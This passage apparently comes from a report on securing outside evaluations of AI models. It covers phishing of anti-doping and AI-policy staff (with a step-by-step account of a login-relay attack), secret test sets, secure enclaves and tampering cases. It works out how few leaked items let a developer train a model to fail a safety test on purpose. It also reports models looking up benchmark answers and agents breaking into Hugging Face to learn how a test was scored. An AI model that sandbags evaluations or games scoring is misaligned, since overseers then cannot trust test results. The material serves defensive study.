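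The Dutch defence intelligence service, the MIVD, broke up the operation after the men had switched the equipment on. The men left it behind, and data on one device showed that it had connected to Wi-Fi at the Lausanne hotels in September 2016. Rappler reported that Dutch security services said they had expelled four Russian agents.

The four also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April. According to the indictment, they meant to travel to the Spiez laboratory, which was analysing the poison from England for the OPCW. An outside laboratory that handles one sample can hold much the same secret information as the inspectorate that sent it. AI evaluators have similar partners, so someone who could not get into AISI might try a company that helped to build its test network.

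Hackers seem to have remained interested in anti-doping records. In August 2024 a breach at Poland's anti-doping agency, POLADA, exposed athletes' data on the internet, and Polish officials reportedly suspected a group backed by a hostile state. There appears to be no public account of this breach as detailed as the American indictment, so the case is modest evidence that such attacks continued after the GRU officers were named, and it does not show which defence failed.

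### Invitations to AI experts

AI policy experts receive many genuine invitations to join committees and comment on drafts, which makes a false one hard to notice. The security company Proofpoint tracks a hacking group it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In July 2026, according to Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the group ran several phishing campaigns that impersonated prominent economists and AI figures, including Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office. In February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude.

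Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes how the attack worked:

1. The target received a friendly email with no link in it, perhaps an invitation to an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist.
2. If the target replied, the hackers sent a shortened link to what they said was further information.
3. The link led through a check for automated visitors to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with a few tempting documents.
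4. A click on a document opened what looked like a separate browser window with a login form. It was really a picture of a window, drawn inside the hackers' own page.
5. The page passed everything the target typed to Microsoft's real servers at once, including the one-time code from a phone. Microsoft accepted the login.
6. The hackers' software was built to collect the session cookies, small files that tell a website that a browser has already logged in. Whoever has them can use the account without the password.

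The last two steps are the main advance on 2016. Many organisations now ask for a code as well as a password to guard against password theft, but TA419's page collects both. Attackers other than spies also use this technique. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes another campaign that relayed logins in the same way, using alarming messages about staff conduct as bait.

The recent campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university centre on technology and democracy. He told Reuters that the email had felt "slightly, nebulously off", and he discovered the fraud by asking other people in the field. Proofpoint attributes the campaign to China based on the group's malware, servers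 and choice of targets. Beijing has long denied spying by hacking.

Proofpoint sells protection against this kind of email, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Reuters independently obtained Engler's account, which confirms that the messages existed but not who sent them. Reuters describes attempts without naming anyone who lost an account. The targets worked on regulation, export controls and national strategy, and Proofpoint inferred that the senders were interested in US policymaking more than in technology alone.

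The same company had found a campaign closer to AI laboratories in 2024. According to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, a China-linked group called UNK_SweetSpecter targeted people working on generative AI in universities, government and private companies, including OpenAI employees. Staff at an evaluator often belong to both groups, since they test models and advise officials on the results.

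### Who is responsible for which defence

Hurel and colleagues list controls for outside access to AI models and divide the responsibility for them. The rows below show the controls relevant to logins, partners and staff.

| Control | Risk it addresses in the RUSI list | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication and hardware security keys | Credential compromise | Developer |
| Least privilege | Credential compromise | Developer |
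| Logins that expire automatically | Access persistence | Developer |
| Checklists for ending access; search for dormant accounts | Access persistence | Developer and evaluator |
| Session logging and review | Model theft | Developer and evaluator |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | Credential compromise | Developer and evaluator |
| Security screening of staff | Model theft | Developer and evaluator |
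| Vetting of outside organisations | Weaponisation | Developer and evaluator |
| Assessment of the evaluator's security before access | Credential compromise | Developer and evaluator |

In the full list, no control is the evaluator's responsibility alone, and the developer is responsible for every technical one. That makes sense for logins to the developer's model, but not for the evaluator's own mailbox and servers, which hold the transcripts and draft reports, because a developer can't set up security keys for another organisation's email. Evaluators therefore have to take responsibility for the technical controls on their own systems too.

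When two organisations share responsibility for a system, each can reasonably assume that the other is watching for intruders. This may have happened with the Rio account, since WADA ran the database and the IOC ran the logins. A contract can prevent this by naming one person responsible for each control and setting a date by which that person must confirm that it works.

### What each control would have stopped

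A hardware security key would probably have stopped more of these attacks than any other single measure. When someone registers a key with a website, the key creates a secret number and ties it to that site's address. At each login, the site sends a fresh random challenge, the browser adds the address of the page that is actually open, and the key signs both with the secret number for that address. A fake page has a different address, so even if it fools the user, the key has no secret number for it and produces nothing that the hackers could pass on to Microsoft. Passkeys use the same method but can be stored on a phone or laptop, and Proofpoint recommends them to TA419's likely targets.

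If WADA, the IOC and USADA had required such keys, the stolen passwords would have been useless on their own. Hackers can still get around keys in two common ways. If a website accepts a texted code when the key is missing, they can use a fake page to collect the code. They can also exploit account recovery, and WADA switched off its self-service password reset on the day it learned of the break-in. Keys also give little protection once malware is running on a laptop whose owner has already logged in, as happened in Lausanne.

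Least privilege means giving each account only the rights that its user needs. It may be the reason the GRU had to send people to Brazil, if the Justice Department is right that the logins stolen from WADA's own staff could not open the medical files. The rule was relaxed for the IOC official's account. If that account had displayed only current exemptions, and only for athletes with a positive test, the hackers would have obtained far less. The USADA case shows that the rule has to cover documents as well as accounts. An evaluator can store its reports in one protected place and email colleagues a link, so that a thief who gets into a mailbox of 90,000 messages won't find any transcripts there.

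Expiry dates on logins would have helped in 2016. The Olympics ended on 21 August, and the first known intrusion came on 25 August. If the Games logins had expired at the closing ceremony, the hackers would have lost one of their two ways in before they used it, although the IOC official's ordinary administrator login would still have worked. Some officials still had samples to follow up, so a sensible policy would have closed most accounts on 21 August and required someone to renew the others one at a time. AI tests have end dates too, so a developer can set an evaluator's login to expire on the last day of testing.

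A program's access to files should have an expiry date, just as a person's should. Hurel and colleagues describe how thieves in 2025 stole the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records. A token lets one program into another without a password or a code, so security keys would not have stopped the thieves. They took large volumes of data and searched it for more passwords. An evaluator may not realise that connecting a transcription service or an AI assistant to its files creates a partner account.

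The RUSI list leaves out travel devices, a serious omission given that the GRU targeted travelling staff. The usual arrangement is a spare laptop with no stored email, a login that opens only the files for that trip, and a complete wipe on return. Staff connect through a mobile phone instead of the hotel's Wi-Fi. This arrangement would have kept the Lausanne hackers from using a laptop to reach the agency's network in Canada. A VPN alone would not have been enough, since the hackers stole USADA's VPN login along with the email password. A mobile connection is not safe from the host country's government, so the most sensitive material should stay at home.

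The target's best defence against the Wi-Fi attack from a car in The Hague would have been to keep sensitive systems off Wi-Fi. The MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, stopped that attack, but few evaluators can count on an intelligence service to protect them in this way.

Session logs record who opened what and when, so although they can't prevent a first theft, somebody who reads them can prevent the next. WADA learned of the intrusion on 13 September, after two bulk exports eight days apart. An alarm on the first export might have prevented the second. WADA had already had a warning earlier in August, when somebody used a stolen password to open the ADAMS account of the whistleblower Yuliya Stepanova. After the leak, it increased logging and monitoring.

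AISI asks developers not to log its tests, but the two sides can still agree on a limited log. The developer would record the account, time, place and amount of data, while the evaluator would keep the only record of the content. That should be enough to reveal a login from an unexpected country or a sudden large download.

Vetting staff would not have stopped any of the attacks in this chain. The IOC official was a victim, and a background check cannot predict who will stay in an unsafe hotel. Vetting is meant for insiders, such as the contractors who obtained a working key to Anthropic's models in April 2026. Checking the identity of new contacts can help, however, and it protected Engler. The FBI (2025) warns people not to assume that a message from a current or former senior US official is authentic. A good habit is to call the supposed sender on a number from an independent source before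 replying, because TA419 sent its malicious link only to people who answered.

Security checks on partners have to be done first, even though they are last in the order of controls. Before the Games, WADA could have asked the IOC whether the Rio accounts could be opened with only a password, how many people could read every exemption, and who would close the accounts afterwards. Honest answers would have exposed most of the weaknesses that the GRU used. None of these would have come up on a form with only a general question about whether the partner "takes security seriously".

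### The risk of shutting evaluators out

Developers have good reason to be careful about who gets access to their models. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and a full copy of it, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. After cases like that, refusing access is the safe choice for a company's security team, because the team gets blamed for a leak but gets no credit for a good evaluation.

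When a developer refuses an evaluator access over security concerns, the public bears the risk, because an evaluator who sees less of a model is more likely to miss something dangerous. Hurel and colleagues write that fears about security may be stifling outside evaluation. They cite research which found that some major AI companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models, and a UK government paper which reported that evaluators struggle to get the information they need. A developer can also use security as an excuse. If it alone decides whether an evaluator is secure enough, it can turn away a critical one without answering the criticism.

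Small organisations face a simpler problem, which is money, but some controls cost far less than others. At around $50 per security key, an evaluator with ten employees could give everyone a main key and a spare for $1,000. Expiry dates and narrower reading rights mainly require attention, and two or three shared travel laptops would be enough for a group that size. A formal outside audit or a system of personnel clearances can cost many times as much. In the sports cases, the cheap measures would have stopped most of the damage, while personnel screening would have stopped none. These attacks are few and old, and a determined state would look for another way in once the easy ones were closed. Still, they suggest that developers should insist on the basic controls and be slower to demand expensive ones from everyone.

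Shared standards would reduce the cost further. If five evaluators each work with five developers, and each developer runs its own security assessment of each evaluator, that makes 25 assessments, most of them covering similar questions on different forms. If the developers accepted a common assessment, each evaluator would need only one, or five in total. Hurel and colleagues propose such joint standards and want evaluators as well as developers to help write them. This reply to the objection is still largely a plan, because when they published in May 2026, no international standard for outside access existed, and OpenAI's vetting scheme for security researchers covered only cybersecurity.

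The other half of the plan is tiered access. The RUSI study uses a scale with three levels:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind each word, and may be able to train it further.
- **AL3:** the evaluator can inspect everything, including the weights and training data.

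A university researcher who needs only AL1 would not have to meet the requirements for handling weights. The idea is sound, but the scale measures how far an evaluator can see into a model, and deeper access is not always more dangerous. If the developer has switched off the safeguards, an evaluator can obtain a dangerous transcript just by giving the model a task and reading what it does. A tester at AL1 may then need better security than one at AL2 who studies word probabilities in harmless text. Developers could fix this by basing the requirements on both the depth of access and the worst material the test is likely to produce.

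An independent assessor could resolve the conflict of interest. The developer would have to accept any evaluator that passed the assessment, or explain a refusal in writing to a regulator. Developers may object, with some justice, that they would then bear the loss from somebody else's mistake. A contract can require the evaluator to report a breach quickly, but a small charity could never pay for a stolen model.

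If evaluators can't afford their own secure systems, the developer could provide the machines and let the evaluators work inside its network. That removes most of the expense and nearly all the travel risk. But it puts the evaluators' secret questions on computers the developer controls, unless the two sides use something like a secure enclave.

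## Keeping test sets secret while using them

A test question is useful only if it reaches the model, and whoever runs the model can record it. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the developer's server has to decrypt the question before the model can read it. Sending only a hash of the question would not work either, because the model needs the actual words. Websites can store passwords as hashes because they only need to check whether two strings match.

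### What each side wants to hide

The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They define it as a situation in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

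An evaluator might need access to things the developer wants to keep secret, such as the weights or the training data. The developer has no good reason to read the test questions, but it does need to know that the testers are staying within agreed limits and protecting whatever access they have. The simplest way to check is to watch them work, which also reveals the questions.

Evaluators object to revealing test questions mainly because of contamination. Bucknall and colleagues add that questions about cyberattacks or other matters of national security can be harmful in themselves. They also argue for hiding a test's method, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure, and cut emissions only then. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because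 it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model.

Secrecy can, however, limit how much a developer helps evaluators. After METR (then called ARC) tested one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access and better information about the model, though they might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows. A developer can also advise evaluators before the test begins. To do so, it needs to know roughly what they are looking for, but not the questions or the answer key.

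### Five ways to run a test

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, illustrates several ways to keep a test set secret while using it. It tests how models respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to weapons.

| Arrangement | Example | Who could copy the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Public set | 1,200 AILuminate demonstration prompts on GitHub | Anyone, including a model with internet access |
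| Public set with a private remainder | AILuminate's practice prompts and official test | Anyone, for the public part; the test's operator and the developers of tested models, for the rest |
| Set released only to vetted users | Reserve AILuminate prompts used by the evaluator AVERI | Every approved user |
| Evaluator-run test through the developer's interface | The semi-private set of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark | The evaluator and the developer |
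| Test inside a secure enclave | AVERI's 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The evaluator, unless the enclave fails |

MLCommons put the demonstration prompts online so that anyone could try the benchmark. A public set lets outsiders find bad questions and check a developer's claims, but its scores soon become hard to interpret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and a finding that contamination inflates the scores of larger models more.

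A model can cheat on a public test set even if its training data didn't include it. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in late 2025 that the evaluation company Scale AI had caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Evaluators can cut off the internet, but *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cyber test may then stop resembling a real attack, because real attackers are online. If a question is private and concerns an unpublished flaw, evaluators can leave the internet on, because the answer isn't there to look up.

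Publishing part of a test set and keeping the rest private preserves some of the benefits of openness. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* If a model does much better on the public half, it was probably trained on those prompts. MLCommons still exposes the private half whenever it tests a model that runs on its developer's servers.

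Developers can also adapt to a private test without seeing it. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses about half the prompts and the same private scoring model as the official test. MLCommons doesn't let developers publish practice scores under its name, but a developer could still try many versions of a model and submit the one that scored best. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, before releasing Llama 4. Limiting the number of practice runs would make this harder.

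Releasing a test set only to vetted users suits questions that are dangerous to publish but that several organisations need. However, secrecy then depends on the least careful organisation. If ten organisations each have a 2% chance of leaking the set in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. MLCommons limited access to the AILuminate reserve by holding the suppliers who wrote the prompts to strict non-disclosure terms and not giving the prompts to most members of its own working groups.

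Most outside tests of proprietary models still go through the developer's interface. The creators of ARC-AGI accept that this is risky, so they keep a "semi-private" set for such tests and a fully private one that they do not send to commercial interfaces. They therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain any data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise.

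Axios reported that researchers often have to share a single access point with other testers, and that the developer limits how many requests they can send. Sharing an access point also makes test questions easier to steal, because its log would contain little else, while ordinary traffic to a popular model mixes them with millions of other messages. A hacker who broke into one developer could collect the questions of several evaluators at once.

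Evaluators need to protect scoring material as well as test questions. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July apparently wanted to learn how their test was scored.

### How many leaked questions it takes

Someone can make a dangerous model pass a safety test without having the whole test set. Suppose the set has 200 items and the evaluator raises an alarm if the model solves at least half. The model can solve 60%, so it should solve about 120. A cheat obtains some of the items and trains the model to solve only 5% of those, without reducing its underlying ability.

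Each leaked item lowers the expected number of solutions by 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. With *k* leaked items, the model solves 120 − 0.55*k* on average. This falls below 100 when *k* exceeds 36.4, so 37 leaked items are enough. The average score is then 49.8%, even though the cheat has seen less than a fifth of the test.

Scores vary around the average, so a cheat with 37 items would avoid setting off the alarm only about half the time. With about 56 items, the chance would rise to 95%. A careful cheat might not want many more, because a score far below those of similar models would look suspicious.

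The evaluator can look for the cheat by writing new items of equal difficulty and comparing the scores. The model solves 60% of the new items, since nobody has trained it to fail them, and 49.8% of the old ones. Whether a gap of about 10 percentage points means anything depends on its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. For *n* new items, this is approximately

√(0.498 × 0.502 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / *n*).

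| New items | Standard error of the gap | Expected gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.8 points | 1.3 | 37% |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 2.1 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 3.5 points | 2.9 | 89% |

The last column assumes that the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest developer. With 50 new items, the evaluator would miss the cheat more than half the time. Writing 200 would double the size of the test, and the evaluator would still miss a third of cheats. No number of new items can raise the gap above 2.9 standard errors, because the score on the 200 old items still varies by chance.

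A record of who has seen each item would help far more. If the evaluator knows that the 37 items were once in a mailbox that hackers broke into, it can score them separately. The model should solve about 22 of them but solves only about two, a gap that is almost impossible by chance. Evaluators should therefore log every time an item goes to a contractor, a developer's server or a colleague's laptop, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

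The comparison with new items also assumes that the model has learned to fail only the items it was trained on. Training may generalise, so that the model does badly on anything that resembles the test. Its scores on old and new items would then both fall, leaving no gap between them. To detect this, an evaluator would have to notice that the model does better at the same kind of task in a different format.

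The same comparison can expose ordinary benchmark cheating. Rivals may already doubt a high benchmark score, but few people have a reason to question a model that appears harmless.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that the evaluator puts in every file of the test set and nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. The evaluator can also give a finished model the first half of the code. If the model supplies the rest, it almost certainly trained on a file that contained the code.

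Placing a code beside the test questions works well against accidents, such as a program that collects web pages for training and picks up a copy of the test. It is close to useless against a thief, who can easily delete the code. Even an accidental leak may go undetected, because people often copy a question into a forum or a paper without the code. A model that cannot complete the code may therefore still have seen the questions.

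When an evaluator tests a model through a developer's interface, the developer's filter will not detect the test prompts in the server logs unless they include the code. But if they do include it, a model that has learned what such codes mean can detect that it is being tested.

### Differently worded copies

An evaluator that shares a test set with several organisations can give each one a slightly different copy. One copy might begin an item with "Which of these compounds" and another with "Which compound below". Two wordings for each of 20 items give 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible versions of the test set. If a copy appears online, the evaluator can look up which recipient had that combination of wordings. The list of combinations has to be as secure as the test itself, because a thief could use it to frame another recipient.

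A thief who publishes only part of the set reveals less about whose copy leaked. Five marked items with two wordings each allow only 32 combinations, so at least two of 40 recipients must share one. Two recipients who compare their copies can also find the differences and mix the wordings. Anyone can ask a language model to paraphrase the whole set, which removes the marks but leaves the questions just as useful for training.

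Differences in substance between copies are harder to remove by paraphrasing than differences in wording. The evaluator could give each recipient a few unique questions, or change the numbers in a calculation so that the correct answer differs between copies. The thief can still leave out the marked questions, and the evaluator must make sure that every version is equally difficult.

None of this identifies a thief who keeps the stolen questions private, because the evaluator has no stolen copy to examine. A state-linked group that wants to prepare its own country's models for the test has no reason to publish the questions. The evaluator might still test whether a model assigns a higher probability to one recipient's wording than to another's. This requires access to the model's word probabilities, and it would not work if the thief had paraphrased the questions before training.

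### Rotation and retirement

Replacing test items regularly is useful even if the evaluator never learns of a theft. MLCommons (2026) built AILuminate with reserve prompts for this purpose. AILuminate scored highest overall in an assessment of 26 benchmarks, with 75 for longevity, but MLCommons still expects it to degrade and has set up a system to keep supplying new prompts.

How long a stolen copy stays useful depends on how quickly the evaluator replaces items. Suppose the evaluator in the example replaces 50 of its 200 items every three months, and a thief copied all 200 just before the first change. The thief knows 150 of the current items after three months, 100 after six and 50 after nine. Since 37 known items are enough to bring the average score below the alarm, the copy remains useful for nearly a year. A thief who stole only 37 items would have about 28 left after the first change,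 too few to bring the average below the alarm.

Rotating test items does not protect them from a hacker who can get back in. A hacker with lasting access to an evaluator's mailbox will receive each new batch when the staff do, and one who copies the reserve already has next year's test. Evaluators should therefore keep the reserve on separate, offline storage, which can't be reached with a stolen login, and take out only the items they need.

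New items must also be as difficult as the old ones, or the evaluator will mistake an easier test for a better model. The evaluator can check this without exposing any questions by giving both sets to an open model on its own computers, provided the developer finished training the model before the theft. This comparison does not work for tasks far too hard for the open model, which are often the ones that matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

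The evaluator can publish a harmless retired item so that outsiders can judge the quality of the test. An item that contains a working exploit or a step towards a weapon needs the same protection after retirement as before. Rotation suits some tests better than others. A few experts can realistically write fifty new knowledge questions in three months, but a simulated network like Zero Energy takes longer than that to build.

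### How an enclave keeps both secrets

A secure enclave is meant to prevent anyone from recording the questions, whereas canary strings, marked copies and rotation limit the damage after somebody has done so. Its basic purpose is to protect a customer from the company that rents out the computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a new key that it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

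A test needs protection when the two parties using it don't trust each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each enters a number only after checking that the enclave is running exactly that program.

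In an AI test, the weights and the questions take the place of the numbers. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals*, which uses a program called PySyft from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a rented machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special rights.
2. As the machine loads each layer of software, it computes a hash of the layer. The processor signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
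3. Each side requests the signed list and compares it with the hashes it expects. It includes a random number in the request, so that nobody can answer with an old list. If anything differs, it sends no data.
4. If necessary, each side provides a mock version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that works with the real one.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and its own code. Both encrypt what they send, and only the enclave has the key.
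6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, but a checking program confirms that these parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side they agreed on, and shuts down.

The sixth step lets an evaluator accept code it cannot read. The millionaires could both read the whole program, but a developer's code may reveal how its model works. Large programs consist of small operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are not secret. The evaluator can therefore accept the code as long as every operation in it comes from a list of harmless ones.

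### What attestation proves

The check in the third step, called attestation, proves that a genuine chip from a particular manufacturer has loaded software with particular hashes. To know what that software does, somebody has to compile the published source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise, an evaluator knows that the software has not changed since the last check but not whether it is safe.

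Attestation does not prove that the software is free of flaws or that the weights in the enclave belong to the model the public will use. A developer could load a weaker model, or one it had trained to fail, and the enclave would accurately report the wrong model's score.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes a way to detect whether a developer has switched models after the test. The test enclave publishes a signed result in a public log, including hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The developer later serves the model to customers from another enclave, which checks that the weights have the same hash. A customer can then verify that a reply came from the model that received the published score. This method detects a swapped model but not one trained to fail leaked questions, because that model has the same hash before and after release. It also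 requires the developer to serve its customers from enclaves, a much larger commitment than running one test in them.

### What the pilots have shown

OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic ran the first trial between a developer and a government evaluator in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial was tiny. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest. AISI could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

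Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype at Cambridge in 2025 and used it to test Llama 3.1 with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The prototype ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models, and they had to compress the model to fit. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU.

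GPUs with built-in enclaves have since made the cost much less of an obstacle. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had used one to test a proprietary model on confidential questions. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite prompts from the AILuminate reserve that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

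Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on Nvidia's own measurements of the chip rather than on the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test, and it gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can complete such a test with assets they both care about. It is weaker evidence that the secrets were safe, because the account comes from the participants, including the model's owner and the software's makers, and describes no attempt by an outsider to break in.

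### The remaining weaknesses

The pilot fell short of the procedure in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose. Google could not rewrite all of its code with approved open functions in the time available, which left some code that nobody could inspect or check. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system's hashes, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. And a Google service signed and verified the attestation report.

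Google therefore owned the model, the data centre and the service that verified the enclave. The evaluators had to trust Google not to use its control of any of these to read their questions. This setup was still more secure than testing through Google's own interface, where Google could have read the prompts without breaking into anything, but it did not guarantee that Google could not read them.

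The problem is more serious when an attacker has physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device that costs less than $1,000 to build. The device sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. Researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection. The Google pilot relied on the same Intel technology and an Nvidia chip.

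SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the machine, so a remote hacker cannot use it directly. The data centre's owner has that access, and so might a government that can order entry to the building or an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. There is no sign that anyone tried the attack during the pilot, but the attack undermines the usual assumption that a cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to read an enclave's contents.

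One remedy is to rent the machine from a company with no stake in the result, as the 2024 trial did when it connected Anthropic and AISI through Microsoft's cloud. The evaluator would also want someone other than the developer to verify the attestation. Repeating a test on enclaves from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, since a forger would have to defeat them all. But Schnabl and colleagues warn that this weakens secrecy, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak the questions.

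Model size is another limit. The pilot's model fitted on a single GPU, but the largest models need many, and the connections between them must also be protected. Even when traffic is encrypted, its timing can reveal information. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, asks for enclaves that better resist such indirect leaks and offer stronger assurance, which suggests that officials do not consider the present ones good enough. NIST has begun working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' material.

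Enclaves currently suit lists of questions better than tests like Zero Energy. A cyber agent needs tools and a network to attack, and every connection out of the enclave could leak the weights or the questions. If the simulated network stays outside, whoever runs it can see what the model does. Hiding the test from the developer also stops the developer from watching for misuse, so a dishonest tester could collect dangerous answers. The developer and tester could agree on automatic limits inside the enclave, such as a maximum number of prompts and a fixed list of people who may receive the output.

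Cryptography might one day remove the need to trust the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. But Schnabl and colleagues note that these proofs are orders of magnitude slower for language models, and most proposals for using them in audits still let the developer see the test.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' material and tells each only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology and would work for a simulated network as well as for a list of questions. But it requires developers to give up some control, and it would put the weights and test sets of several organisations in one place, so a state-linked group could get both by breaking into a single organisation.

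## Making tampering detectable

A test can stay secret throughout and still give a false result, because whoever controls the building or the computer may change the evidence. Russian doping tests provide two well-documented examples, one involving bottles of urine in 2014 and the other a laboratory's database nearly five years later.

### The bottles at Sochi

Nobody should be able to take the cap off a doping sample bottle without visible damage. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials got around the caps, the anonymous code numbers and the B bottles. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate after Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of the Moscow laboratory, told his story to American journalists in May 2016. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, describes the method:

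1. Before the Games, selected athletes supplied several bottles of clean urine. The FSB, Russia's security service, kept them in freezers next to the Sochi laboratory.
2. After giving a sample at the Games, the athlete photographed the form that showed its code number and sent the picture to a sports official. The laboratory then knew whose sample was whose.
3. An FSB officer left the athlete's clean urine to thaw. Rodchenkov's deputy added salt or water until its density matched the figure on the form.
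4. At night Evgeny Kudryavtsev, the only laboratory employee with access to the store of B bottles, passed both of the athlete's bottles through a hole in the wall.
5. The men in the next room replaced the urine and passed the bottles back.

They waited until the last foreign staff had left for the night. KCUR (2016), a Kansas City radio station, reported that the hole was close to the floor and that somebody covered it during the day.

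McLaren's forensic expert removed some caps of the same kind and found that this left scratches on the inside, visible only under a microscope. He then examined 117 bottles from athletes under suspicion. McLaren writes in one place that all 117 had such marks, but in another that leaked urine hid the inside of three caps, so 114 is the safer figure. In a later batch from Moscow, the expert found one bottle without marks, not knowing that Rodchenkov had already said nobody had swapped it.

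Six of the Sochi samples contained more salt than a healthy human body can produce, and two contained too little. DNA was less useful, because most athletes had supplied their own clean urine. But officials had added some athletes to the scheme at short notice, and samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

The salt is the most useful detail for anyone designing a test. Staff at the testing station recorded each sample's density before the bottles reached the laboratory. The swappers had to make the clean urine match that figure, and the salt they added was evidence that a chemist could find years later.

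These traces were better evidence of the scheme than of any one athlete's guilt. According to the IOC's *Forensic analysis of Sochi samples* (2017), McLaren's evidence was insufficient for individual cases, so the IOC ordered more forensic work. Champod's *Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained* (2017) covers the marks inside the caps of 127 bottles. In the appeal *Alexander Legkov vs IOC*, arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) treated scratches, salt and DNA as indirect evidence.

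### The database in Moscow

The Moscow laboratory kept its results in its own database. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy that covered January 2012 to August 2015. The copy included suspicious initial test results that the laboratory had never reported, and WADA wanted to check them against the original. In September 2018 WADA reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA received authentic data by the end of the year.

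A WADA team went to Moscow on 17 December but could not agree with its hosts on the terms of access. In January a team copied more than 23 terabytes of data. CAS's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020) describes what had happened on the laboratory's computers before the copy was made.

| Date | Changes |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Deletion of at least 450 database backups; overwriting of empty disk space with zeros; removal of the log entries that recorded these commands |
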